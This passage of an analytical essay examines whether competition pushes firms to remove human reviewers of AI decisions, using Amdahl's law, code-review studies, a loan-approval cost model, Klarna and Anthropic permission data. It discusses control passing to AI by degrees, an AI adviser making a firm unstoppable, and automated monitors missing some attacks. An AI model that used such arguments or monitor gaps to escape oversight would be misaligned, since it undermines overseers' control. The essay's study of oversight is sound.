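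Even if the specialisation reply is right, it weakens only the claim about intelligence. It may help the economic claim, because if most of the work goes into a predictor that anyone can use as a tool, turning it into an agent takes only a small addition. Sotala and Yampolskiy worried about oracles for much the same reason. Eric Drexler goes further in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). According to Gwern, who lists it as further reading, Drexler accepts that agency has benefits but still expects tools for narrow domains to win economically.

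### Control handed over by degrees

Sotala returned to the subject on his own in the 2016 blog series and in a 2018 book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*. In the blog series, he argued that if a company's competitors have AIs running their businesses, it will want its own AIs to be smarter and more autonomous than theirs. He expected an AI to run a business well partly because it would work for a single purpose, while office politics weakens any large organization. This is a reason to replace a large staff, but a lender could keep one director to approve the AI's plans without bringing back office politics.

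In the chapter, Sotala explains how control could pass to AI without anyone deciding to put an AI in charge. A company can give an existing system more responsibilities, or it can upgrade the system or add a new one with abilities that no earlier system had. These two approaches often overlap. When an upgraded system takes over work that people used to do, it becomes more powerful, and fewer people remain involved.

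The online lender might let its system set interest rates as well as judge applications. It might later install an upgrade that lets the system read bank statements itself, instead of relying on a clerk's summaries. The clerk had no formal power to approve or reject applicants but may have noticed forged statements and told a loan officer, in which case the company would lose a check that its managers didn't know about.

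This account makes the argument more believable because it doesn't require managers to take one large and obviously risky step. But it explains how firms might drift into giving AI systems autonomy better than it explains why they would have to. A company that requires an officer to sign each loan can keep that rule through any number of upgrades.

The chapter also discusses the cost of human reviewers, which the 2013–2015 survey had mostly left implicit. Sotala cites the philosopher Robert Sparrow's reasons why governments want autonomous weapons: remote control uses scarce communications bandwidth that an enemy can jam, human reactions are too slow for air combat, and drone operators are expensive and make mistakes when bored. The operators' salaries are a cost of human control, and Sotala suggests that companies have a similar incentive to save on salaries and mistakes. For a firm that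 isn't in a hurry, these savings are a better reason than speed to remove its reviewers, though reviewers may also prevent mistakes that cost more than their wages.

Sotala thought the incentive would be self-reinforcing, because companies have more reason to turn control over to AI systems as those systems make up more of the economy. He doesn't explain why in the blog post, but the chapter contains a possible explanation from the engineer J. Storrs Hall. AIs that think faster than people could also share insights with one another faster, so they would do better to trade among themselves. Hall imagined such a community growing from the equivalent of 30,000 people to about 5 billion in a decade, doubling roughly every seven months.

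Hall's numbers are speculative, but a modest version of the idea could affect the lender quite soon. If borrowers used AI agents that applied to twenty lenders at once and accepted the first good offer, an officer who took an hour over each file would lose many loans. The lender's customers would push it to decide faster, even if its rivals decided no faster than before.

Competition is only one of the routes to AI autonomy that Sotala describes. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, his own summary of the chapter, also lists criminal or terrorist motives, ethical objections to confining an AI, confidence that it is safe, and desperation. He calls the scenarios disjunctive because any one of them could be enough, so refuting the economic argument would not rule out the others. This is a fair defence of his overall concern about AI, but it does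 not strengthen the case that competition would push firms toward autonomy.

An AI might also control a company that never gave it permission to act. Sotala imagines Google following an AI strategic adviser whose recommendations make the company more and more powerful, until it takes questionable actions that society cannot stop. This is a larger version of the survey's worry about reviewers who no longer check.

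Sotala discusses whether malfunctions might stop the process, and thinks they would deter established companies more than start-ups. He also warns that without sufficient regulation there could be a "race to the bottom of human control". Someone who appears to be Sotala commented under the copy of his summary on the forum LessWrong that regulation might help if many corporations began to run their daily business with early forms of AGI, but that effective rules would have to get many details right.

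### The versions compared

Omohundro, Gwern and Sotala describe pressures that could affect an ordinary company, while Miller's argument applies mainly to AGI developers. The table includes the survey for comparison.

| Author | Date | Source of the advantage | Kind of rivalry | What could stop or slow the process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | 2012 | Profit from developing AGI; none from autonomy as such | AGI developers who each expect another to take the risk | Investors who expect to gain no more than anyone else |
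| Omohundro | 2013–2014 | Speed and cheap copying | Traders, bidders, automated businesses and armies | No brake on autonomy itself; he proposes proofs of safety to limit the harm |
| Sotala and Yampolskiy | 2013–2015 | Mainly speed | Opponents in fast domains with high stakes | Regulation, with mixed hopes |
| Gwern | 2016, later revised | Speed, cost, fewer errors and greater intelligence | Users of agents against users of tools, in markets and in war | Regulation, and fear of rare or widespread failures |
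| Sotala | 2016 | Cost, speed, intelligence and unity of purpose | Companies whose competitors let AI run the business | Large losses if the AI malfunctions |
| Sotala | 2018 | The same, including savings on human controllers | Companies and states that compete to reduce human control | Sufficient regulation, and losses from malfunctions |

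## When a human reviewer becomes the bottleneck

Omohundro, Gwern and the 2013–2015 survey all relied on the claim that waiting for a person slows an AI system down. This is true almost by definition, since any check takes time. It is harder to say how long the delay is and whether it hurts the company. The delay depends mostly on how much of the work stays with people, and a formula from computer engineering shows how.

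### Amdahl's law

In the 1960s, the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a process has a limited effect, because the other parts still take as long as before. The blog post *Amdahl's law and agentic coding* illustrates this with a recipe that needs 15 minutes of chopping and 45 of roasting. Buying pre-cut vegetables makes the preparation fifteen times faster, reducing it to one minute, but the total time falls by only 23%, from 60 minutes to 46.

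To apply the law to an AI system and its reviewer, let h be the share of the original working time that stays with people, and let s be the machine's speed-up on everything else. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, people now take h and the machine takes (1 − h)/s. So for the job as a whole,

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose a clerk at the online lender used to spend 95 minutes preparing each application and a loan officer spent 5 minutes approving it, so h is 5%. A system that prepares files ten times as fast cuts the total from 100 minutes to 14.5, a speed-up of about 6.9. A system a thousand times as fast cuts it to just over 5 minutes, a speed-up of about 19.6. No system can raise the speed-up above 20, because the officer still takes 5 minutes.

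As the system gets faster, the officer takes up a larger share of the processing time. With the tenfold system, the officer accounts for about a third of the time, and removing the approval step would make the process about 1.5 times as fast. With the thousandfold system, the officer accounts for 98% of the time, and removing the step would make the process about 54 times as fast. The officer works as quickly as before, so reviewers can come to look like an obstacle just because the machines around them have improved.

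### The survey's factor of ninety-nine

Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, which mentions Amdahl's law in a footnote, applies the same relationship to how quickly people might develop AGI with the help of earlier AGIs. They wrote that halving the human involvement required might at most double the speed of development, but that going from 50% human insight to 1% could make it "ninety-nine times faster".

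The statement about halving is correct, but the factor of 99 is about twice what the law allows. If the machine does its share instantly, the speed-up is 1/h, which is 2 when people do 50% of the work and 100 when they do 1%. Going from 50% to 1% therefore makes development 50 times as fast. That factor falls to about 46 if the machine works a thousand times as fast as people, and to only about 5 if it works ten times as fast.

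The survey doesn't explain where the 99 comes from. The figure may come from comparing the 1% case with a project done entirely by people, since a project that runs at 100 times the original speed is, in one sense, 99 times faster. But then the starting point would be 100% human work, not 50%.

The mistake does little to weaken their argument that slow early progress can give a false sense of security. Most of the acceleration comes when people's share is already small, and a factor of 50 shows this about as well as a factor of 99.

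### Turning the law into a case against reviewers

Participants in online debates about AI risk used the law as an argument for taking people out of decisions. A person needs at least a few seconds to make a complex decision, so the owner of a very fast AI must either let it act alone during that time or leave it idle. One participant gave the example of a marketing AI that thinks 3,600 times as fast as a person. It could create an advertisement in two seconds instead of two hours, but a manager would still take a minute to judge the result. The manager couldn't keep up and would have to let the AI run whole campaigns, and eventually perhaps the whole company.

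The arithmetic is right, but a company that keeps its reviewer is slow only compared with a rival that has none. Creating and checking an advertisement used to take 121 minutes. With the AI and the reviewer together it takes 62 seconds, which is about 117 times as fast. A rival without a reviewer takes 2 seconds, which is 31 times as fast again. We can use the law to calculate this gap, but not to tell whether the slower company would lose any customers. Few advertisers could use the 1,800 new advertisements an hour that the rival could produce.

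The example also includes an alternative to removing the manager. A manager who can't approve every advertisement may still approve each campaign, perhaps by reading the plan and looking at ten advertisements out of five hundred. The AI then has autonomy over individual advertisements but not over the campaign. The manager does lose some control, since an offensive advertisement might not be among the ten, but still makes the larger decision, and the human share of the time can fall enormously. The manager has very little control only if this process continues until the one remaining instruction is to make as much money as possible.

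Amdahl's law also assumes that the job stays the same size. The computer scientist John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with faster computers usually take on bigger problems. The lender could likewise have its system compare each application with many more records, rather than answer sooner, while the officer still spent five minutes on the result. The lender would then gain from a faster machine without changing the human check, but only if the more thorough file took no longer to review.

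Finally, the law describes a single job passing through a process, but most companies handle many jobs at once. An officer who averages five minutes per file can approve twelve an hour. If eleven applications arrive each hour, at random times, and some take much longer to review than others, standard queueing theory gives an average of about an hour from arrival to approval, nearly all of it spent in the queue. Adding a second officer cuts the average to just over six minutes.

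A company can often clear a long queue by hiring more reviewers, but hiring doesn't shorten the five minutes a reviewer spends thinking about each file, because two people can't read one file twice as fast. The speed argument for removing the reviewer is strongest when even those five minutes are too long.

### When extra speed is worth having

Sometimes being first decides the result. If two trading programs spot the same underpriced share, the faster one buys it and the slower one gets nothing, however small the lead. A person who needs ten seconds to approve the trade is too late, just like one who needs a minute, so the firm gains nothing by hiring more reviewers or training them to work faster. It has to either let the program trade alone, within limits that people set beforehand, or stay out of this kind of trading.

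In most other work, extra speed soon stops attracting many more customers. Suppose, using invented figures, that the lender loses 30% of its applicants if it takes a week to reply, 5% if it takes an hour, 4% if it takes five minutes, and 3.5% if it takes six seconds. Automating file preparation brings in many customers. Removing the officer afterwards makes the process about 50 times as fast but keeps only one more applicant in 200. The lender may still want to save the officer's salary, but it can hardly claim that it must remove the officer to keep up with competitors.

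Work that now leaves time for human review can speed up until it no longer does. Sotala and Yampolskiy expected financial firms to adopt most advances toward AGI quickly, with little opportunity for a person to vet every decision. If programs become better at judging a company's long-term prospects, they can compete in seconds for bargains that human analysts used to discuss for days. A lender would face similar pressure to decide quickly if its customers' own AI agents accepted the first good offer.

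The survey named three conditions under which autonomous systems would come to dominate a domain: high stakes, adversaries, and a need to act quickly. A need for speed is an obvious reason to remove the reviewer, and adversaries often create that need. But high stakes also make a reviewer more valuable. If the lender starts to make loans ten times as large, it has more reason to keep the officer, because a bad decision costs roughly ten times as much while a five-minute delay costs hardly more than before.

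High stakes favour autonomy only when they make delays as well as errors more harmful. In missile defence, for example, a late response may let the missile through, but shooting down the wrong aircraft is also a disaster. The speed that makes review impractical also removes the chance to correct a mistake. The survey reports that automatic defence systems have malfunctioned and killed people, and that rapid automated trading contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. Sotala and Yampolskiy give both as cases in which a machine can do harm before its supervisor has time to react.

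### What happened to code review

The best evidence on what companies do when machines outpace human reviewers now comes from programming. A programmer who wants to change a shared program normally submits a *pull request*, a proposed change that a colleague can comment on, reject or approve. Approved changes are then merged into the program. Software companies keep detailed records of these reviews.

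*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced a target in June 2025 of doubling the number of pull requests merged per engineer within twelve months, with the help of AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after starting to use AI, and adjusted for changes over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

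The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The main estimate by He and colleagues is that AI raised an individual's output by about 46% at the April 2026 level of use. The exact effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two stricter methods gave smaller average effects that weren't statistically significant at the 5% level. But reviewers had to deal with the extra pull requests whatever caused them.

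The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The table shows the changes in review that He and colleagues found.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |
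| Reviewed automatically by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The company therefore added reviewers, automated much of the checking and reviewed a smaller share of the work by hand, all within about a year. The amount of human review still increased. Multiplying the percentages by the growth in volume gives an estimate that people reviewed roughly 2.4 times as many pull requests as before and commented on about 1.7 times as many. The increase in pull requests with comments was close to the growth in the number of reviewers, which is consistent with the finding that the median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout. That reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled. People seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review and to have quickly approved the rest of their growing load.

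A good change may need no comment, so a silent approval isn't necessarily careless. But the delays also suggest that careful review was the bottleneck. Before AI use took off, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a written human comment took about 63 hours or more from the first piece of work to merging. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all merged pull requests, it peaked near 66 hours, then fell because more of them skipped this kind of review. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by sending work around human reviewers rather than by reviewing faster.

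Hiring more reviewers might not have solved the whole problem. Among pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the final decision. The extra wait for that first review was small by comparison. So the delay came partly from the review itself or the discussion that followed, not just from the queue. The label might also mark changes that were harder in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

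The study strongly supports the premise that human review can become the slowest step, but it gives less support to the rest of the economic argument. The pressure came from the company's own target, which counted merged changes and so rewarded anything that got a change approved. The company also set no limit on spending on AI tools and was unusually keen to use them. The share of changes that were reverted didn't rise, though this is weak evidence about hidden faults. The study doesn't show that the company would have lost customers to a competitor if it had kept its reviewers and grown more slowly.

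### More code than finished software

Things other than review can also hold up a software company. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to match developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones and track what changed afterwards. Coding activity, measured in *commits* (saved sets of changes), rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, by a cumulative 140% once interactive agents were added, and by 180% with agents that work more independently.

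Releases, the versions of software that developers make available to users, increased much less than coding did. According to MIT Sloan, the business school where Demirer works, the 180% increase in coding activity went with about 50% more projects and 30% more releases. LeadDev's *AI isn't making developers more productive* (2026) reports 741% more code written and 20% more releases. The two accounts measure coding differently and disagree about how much releases increased, but both show a large gap between the two.

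By Amdahl's law, if coding became 2.8 times as fast and the whole process only 1.3 times as fast, coding made up about 36% of the original work. Even instant coding would then increase releases by only about 56%. This estimate is rough because it treats counts of commits and releases as measures of speed, and developers may have put more into each release.

Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort more carefully, at 0.25. If AI became 10% cheaper relative to people, firms would use only about 2.5% more AI for each unit of human effort. At that elasticity the two are mostly complements, so a firm with plenty of AI still needs people to make use of it. Amdahl's law, written as a production function, has an elasticity of 0.5, so by this estimate software production depends on its human steps even more than the law implies.

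But besides approval, the human steps include deciding what to build, finding out what users want, and making the parts work together. A company that abolished code review would still have to do all this. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. If users don't want more apps, a company gains little by releasing them sooner, and the reviewer may be delaying something of little value.

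### How developers responded

Many programmers blame review for the bottleneck. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a study of practitioners' writing on the subject, includes posts with titles such as "AI Wrote the Code. Now Nobody Can Review It". Another post's list of AI development "fallacies" includes the idea that dropping human review removes the bottleneck. Posts like these show that the complaint is common, but people frustrated with review are probably more likely to write about it.

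For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers, most with heavy review loads, at a large multinational software company and then surveyed 2,590 others in the summer of 2026. Reviewers said that pull requests had become larger and more numerous, and that pull request authors took less responsibility for code an AI had written for them. Of those asked, 71% said their reviewing had shifted toward broader matters such as design and purpose, while 14% disagreed. Some welcomed this because AI could catch the small mistakes and leave them the more interesting questions.

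Developers who used AI to review code were no more likely to find it easy to keep up with reviews. This seems to be evidence against automation as a fix for the bottleneck, though developers with the longest queues may also be the most likely to try AI review, which would hide any benefit. Only about 9% of those invited took part, and their answers describe how review feels, not how long it takes. The strategies developers rated most helpful were more company support for reviewing and moving some of the work back to authors. For example, Newman and colleagues recommend that authors run an AI review and fix the problems it finds before asking a colleague to look.

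Individual developers have tried other ways to cope. In the blog post *the human is the new bottleneck*, a developer describes letting several AI agents finish before reviewing their work together, because switching attention each time one stops takes a lot of effort. He sometimes chooses to run a single agent when the work needs judgment. He complains that the industry spends nearly all its money on faster and smarter agents, which only lengthens the review queue, and neglects the interface people use to inspect the results. An interface that let a reviewer understand a change in half the time would reduce h without removing anyone.

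A company can also slow the machines down. In *the final bottleneck*, a post from February 2026, a programmer describes an open-source project called Pi that automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't already trust. The programmer doubts that automation can replace the human check. A machine that writes code should also review it before handing it over, so the code that reaches a person has already passed the best automatic review available. A person is still needed because a machine can't be held accountable. An open-source project can turn work away with few consequences, but a company that sells software may find this harder if its customers are waiting for new features.

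Organisations at the extremes have adopted opposite rules on human review. Newman and colleagues report that StrongDM, a software company, tells its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans". They also report that OWASP, a non-profit concerned with software security, and Debian, a volunteer project that maintains a free operating system, require human review of every pull request. All three can obtain fast AI coding tools, so the tools' speed doesn't explain the difference. OWASP and Debian cite security and the need for someone to be responsible, and they accept the resulting delay.

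## What human review is worth to a firm

Organisations that accept the delay of human review presumably think their reviewers prevent enough harm to justify it. Early writers wrote a lot about the time and wages that review requires, but little about what a firm gets in return. A firm has to weigh both, and sometimes it is better off keeping its reviewers even when rivals don't keep theirs.

### When review pays

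Suppose an AI system gets a share p of its decisions wrong, a reviewer catches a share q of those errors, and each error that nobody catches costs the firm L. Reviewing one decision then saves the firm p × q × L on average. If the reviewer's time costs c and the delay costs d, review pays when

p × q × L > c + d

In the online lender example, again with invented figures, the system gets 2% of loans wrong, the loan officer catches half of the errors, and an uncaught error costs $1,000, so each review saves $10 on average. An officer who costs $48 an hour and spends five minutes on a file costs $4 per loan. If the wait drives away one applicant in 200, and each lost loan would have earned $200, the delay costs another $1 per loan. Each review therefore saves the lender $5 more than it costs.

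With these figures, competition favours the lender that keeps its officer. A rival that drops review saves $5 per loan but loses $10, so it has to charge borrowers more or accept lower profits. The economic argument depended on the assumption that an owner whose system acts at once does better than one whose system waits. That assumption is false here, though the rival might take months to find out.

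Any of three changes could reverse the result. If the system's error rate falls to 0.5%, review saves $2.50 but still costs $5. If rivals start to answer instantly and the lender loses four applicants in 100 to them, d rises to $8, and the lender pays $12 to save $10. If only $300 of each loss falls on the lender, perhaps because it sells its loans to investors, review saves the lender $3, although the officer prevents as much harm as before.

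Of these changes, only the arrival of faster rivals is a form of competition. Even a monopolist would dismiss its loan officers if its system became accurate enough, or if someone else bore most of the losses. So when a firm stops reviewing its AI system's decisions, we can't conclude that competitors forced it to. The reason a firm drops review also affects what might stop the trend. If all lenders agreed to wait an hour before answering any application, none would lose customers to a faster rival, but a lender with a very accurate system would still save money by dropping review.

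A firm may drop human review even when it improves the firm's decisions. In the rule, this happens when p × q × L is positive but smaller than c + d. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to use AI agents for some decisions that the agents would make no better than people, or even slightly worse, because the agents save so much effort.

### Whether reviewers improve decisions

The rule assumes that a reviewer only ever corrects errors, but reviewers also spoil good decisions. If the reviewer wrongly changes a share r of the good decisions, and each such change costs the firm M, then one review saves on average

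p × q × L − (1 − p) × r × M

Suppose the loan officer wrongly rejects 1% of the applicants whom the system rightly accepted, and each wrong rejection costs the lender $200 in profit. The value of a review then falls from $10 to about $8. At 3%, it falls to about $4, which is less than the review costs. As the system becomes more accurate, reviews catch fewer of its mistakes, while the loss from wrong rejections remains. A lender with a very accurate system may therefore earn more without a reviewer, even one who works instantly and for free.

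This is roughly what happened in advanced chess. In the 2010s, people who expected humans to remain useful could point to mixed teams of humans and programs that had beaten programs playing alone. But by then the humans' own mistakes were already deciding many games, according to Gwern's history of advanced chess.

Chess is only one task, and a rather unusual one. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that had measured how well people and AI systems performed separately and together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a loan officer does.

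On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, conventionally a small effect. Thomas Malone told MIT Sloan that many people would have expected the combination to do quite a bit better.

A firm can't use this average directly to decide whether to keep its reviewer, because it has to compare the reviewed system with the AI alone, even where people outperform the AI. The separate results for cases where the AI was better and cases where people were better are more useful. Adding a person made results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's own where the AI was better. Where people were better, the combination exceeded their own results by 0.46 standard deviations.

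Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment, using the same set-up for several tasks, in which adding people made the AI's results worse on one task and better on another. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%. The proposed explanation is that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

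The lender can't easily solve the problem by adding explanations to its system's output. Across the experiments, neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence significantly affected how well humans and AI performed together.

These results support the early writers, since they suggest that human review loses its value as AI overtakes people at a task. But the experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so they mostly involved older AI systems, and many participants were students or online workers with little at stake. Measures such as accuracy also usually count every error equally, but a firm would not. If a loan officer reviewing an AI's decisions wrongly rejects ten good applicants and stops one $5,000 fraud, the decisions become less accurate overall. But if each lost customer costs the lender $200, the officer has still saved it $3,000.

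More recent evidence suggests that people can miss even serious and fairly obvious errors. In a test published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one of the commands awaiting their approval with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Anthropic's automated check, a separate program that reviews each action before Claude Code takes it, blocked 89% of the same commands.

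The testers also got worse during a session, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. If the lender's officers caught 13.6% of errors instead of half, a review would save $2.72, and at 5% it would save $1, both less than the $5 it costs.

Real loan officers might well do better than the testers, who worked in an environment built for the study, where a mistake couldn't damage their own projects. Anthropic also published the results to justify making the automated check its default. It gives no figures for how often the testers or the check rejected harmless commands in the experiment, so we have some evidence about q but none about r.

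The results also show that a reviewer's value depends on what else is checking the system. The testers rejected only six dangerous commands that the automated check let through. Adding a person to the check would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%. A firm without the check would have had only the reviewer's poor protection.

### How people use coding agents

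Outside the experiment, Anthropic found that users approve 97% of the actions Claude Code asks permission for. A careful reviewer will approve nearly all the actions if nearly all of them are safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

But when the tool shows users a plan for a whole piece of work, they reject it much more often, 39% of the time. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, since a user may reject a plan that is safe but isn't what they wanted. Still, the difference makes economic sense, because a user can prevent hours of wasted work by reading a plan but usually prevents nothing by reading a routine command.

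Many users no longer read commands before they run. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned off permission requests or told the tool not to ask again before running shell commands (instructions typed directly to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions begin with the requests turned off. Gusto, a company that uses the tool, adopted the automated check because its engineers were so tired of the requests that they were starting to bypass them.

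Competition may have played some part in this. At businesses that adopted the automated check, programmers who used it submitted about 25% more proposed code changes than those who didn't. But the most productive programmers may have been the first to adopt it, and even a monopolist's employees would find constant interruptions annoying. This drawback of review is missing from the early arguments.

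Anthropic's February 2026 study of AI agents also covers customers who build their own agents on the company's models. It examined nearly a million tool calls, which are single actions by an agent, such as running a program or sending a message. About 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and 80% had some safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. When a firm can undo an error cheaply, L is small, so the firm may have little reason to approve each step in advance.

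People appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the steps increase, and that experienced users, who give the tool more independence, may also do more of the complex work. The lower involvement is a little worrying, because complex tasks probably create more chances for errors that are hard to notice.

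These figures are rough because an AI model estimated them from individual tool calls, which don't show whether someone checked the work later. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where a firm can often test the result or restore an earlier version. A company that sells AI also has an interest in showing that people can safely give AI more freedom. The Decoder notes that OpenAI and Microsoft's chief executive similarly argue that AI models can already do more than people ask of them.

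### Klarna and its human agents

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, is a well-known example of a firm that seemed to change its mind about automation. In early 2024 it introduced a customer service chatbot that ran on an OpenAI model. According to OpenAI, in its first month the chatbot handled two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, did as much work as 700 full-time agents, and satisfied customers about as well as people did. Fortune (2024) reported that the average conversation took two minutes, down from 11, and that Klarna expected the chatbot to add $40 million to its profit that year.

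In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had given too much weight to cost, which led to "lower quality", and that it would now recruit people so that customers could always talk to a human. But Ivanova (2025) reports in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* that Klarna had hired only two people under the new scheme and was still not replacing other employees who left. A spokesperson described the company as "very much still AI-first".

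Klarna had never stopped using people for customer service either. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* mentions "the few thousand human agents" who still worked for it through outside contractors. Siemiatkowski hoped to replace them with the new kind of agent. In *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, March (2025) describes how he clarified his remarks within two weeks of the first reports.

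The chatbot then took on more work. By November 2025, according to Customer Experience Dive, Siemiatkowski said it was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. In its results for the last quarter of 2025, Klarna said its headcount had fallen by 49% since late 2022 while its revenue had roughly doubled, and it credited AI with much of the reduction in its costs. These are the company's own claims, and it had a reason to emphasise savings because it had been preparing to sell shares to the public when it introduced the chatbot. Even so, they suggest that Klarna did not give up on automation.

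Klarna's experience is also better evidence about replacing workers than about removing human review. None of these accounts describes agents who approved the chatbot's replies before it sent them. The agents dealt with customers directly, often after the chatbot had failed to help. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the chatbot in 2024, found that it quoted the company's documents and quickly passed him on to a person. This arrangement relies on customers to notice problems, which works fairly well when a refund hasn't arrived but not when the customer believes a wrong answer.

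Still, Siemiatkowski's admission shows how firms could misuse the rule. Klarna could easily measure what its human agents cost, but had more trouble measuring what they were worth. The lender could make the same mistake. If its managers counted only this quarter's unpaid loans, they might set L at $300 when it was really $1,000, and dismiss an officer who was saving them money. Competition might eventually hurt a firm that made this mistake, but it might also encourage the mistake if rivals were boasting about their savings.

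Siemiatkowski also said that being able to reach a human was important for Klarna's brand. Customers and business partners may value a person's involvement even when that person is no more accurate than the machine. The economist Kevin Bryan points out that a firm's partners, suppliers, customers and regulators all have to permit its AI agents to act. In *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon* (2025), he imagines agents negotiating a 20,000-page contract that covers more possibilities than anyone could understand. He asks who would sign it, and whether a person who did should be liable for terms they couldn't read. A firm might keep a human signatory for years because the other side insists on one, even though that person catches no errors and so provides someone to hold responsible but very little human control.

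### Reviewing some decisions and not others

The early arguments mostly compare a system that waits for a person with one that doesn't. Gwern contrasts tools with agents. Sotala and Yampolskiy contrast oracles with free-acting AGIs, though they also discuss operators who supervise a system without approving each action. The contrast is still common. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) models one economy in which AI only assists people and another in which it can fully replace them. The economy with autonomous AI grows an average of 3.8 percentage points faster per year until 2045.

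Sytsma chose these extremes to put bounds on what might happen, and says that a mixture is possible. His autonomous economy also assumes that developers have solved the problems of AI safety. Under the rule for a single firm, this assumption removes most of the reason to pay for review. His result suggests that autonomy might be extremely valuable, but a firm can't use it to decide whether to keep human review for the riskiest 5% of its decisions.

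A firm can apply the rule separately to each kind of decision. Suppose 800 of every 1,000 loans are small and 200 are large. An uncaught error costs $250 on a small loan and $4,000 on a large one, so the average is still $1,000. Reviewing a small loan costs $5 and saves only $2.50, so it lost money even when reviewing every loan was profitable. Reviewing a large loan saves $40. The table shows the lender's gain or loss from review per 1,000 loans, under the original figures and after each of the three changes that made reviewing every loan unprofitable.

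| Situation | Review every loan | Review only large loans |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $5,000 gain | $7,000 gain |
| Error rate falls to 0.5% | $2,500 loss | $1,000 gain |
| Faster rivals raise the cost of delay to $8 | $2,000 loss | $5,600 gain |
| Only 30% of each loss falls on the lender | $2,000 loss | $1,400 gain |

After any one of the three changes, a lender would stop reviewing loans if it had to review all or none of them, but would keep reviewing the large ones if it could set a threshold. With a threshold, its AI system would decide 80% of the loans alone, as the early writers predicted, but those loans would account for only 20% of the possible losses. If all three changes happened together, even reviewing the large loans would lose money, since each review would cost $12 and save $3.

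The system could also refer uncertain cases to an officer, whatever the loan size. Shahidi and colleagues regard learning when to act and when to defer to a person as a central problem in designing AI agents. If the lender's system flagged 100 uncertain loans in every 1,000, and these contained 12 of the 20 errors, an officer who caught half of those 12 would prevent six errors. Reviewing all 1,000 loans would prevent ten errors but cost ten times as much.

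This method misses errors the system is confident about. Thieves can also exploit a size threshold by applying for many loans just below it.

Sampling helps with both problems. Each week, an officer might check 200 small loans, picked at random, after the lender has paid out the money, so the checks delay nobody. They prevent few losses directly, because the officer sees only a fraction of the loans and often sees them too late. Their main value is in warning managers that errors have become more common. If 2% of the loans are wrong and the officer catches half of the errors, the sample will turn up about two a week. If a new kind of forgery raises the error rate to 6%, it will turn up about six. At the normal error rate, six or more would turn up by chance in fewer than one week in 50, so the managers would know within a week or two that something had changed, instead of finding out from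 repayment figures months later.

Sampling is much worse at finding rare but dangerous faults. If one loan in 1,000 has such a fault, a sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of including a faulty loan, and the officer might still overlook it. A firm that fears a single ruinous decision therefore needs to review every decision of that kind, or forbid the system to make them.

Reviewing fewer files can also make each review better. Anthropic's testers paid less attention as requests accumulated, so an officer who reads 20 difficult files a day may catch a larger share of errors than one who reads 100 mostly routine ones. The lender could measure this by adding a few fake applications with known faults to the officer's queue, as the experiment did with dangerous commands.

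An automated check can also provide some of the benefits of review at a lower cost. Suppose the lender used a second program that caught 89% of its system's errors. Only 0.22% of loans would still be wrong when they reached the officer. If the officer caught half of those, each review would save an average of $1.10. Human review would then pay for itself only if an uncaught error cost more than about $4,500. The check would make the lender's system safer, but it would also remove most of the lender's remaining reasons to involve a person, as the early writers predicted.

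This calculation assumes that the remaining errors are no harder for the officer to spot, and that the check works as well on the lender's real mistakes as it did in testing. The second assumption could easily fail if both programs learned from the same repayment records, since a forged payslip that fooled one might fool the other. Attackers can also look for whatever the check misses. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Anthropic's check with artificial attacks. The check initially missed 12% of them, and still missed 7% after Anthropic improved it.

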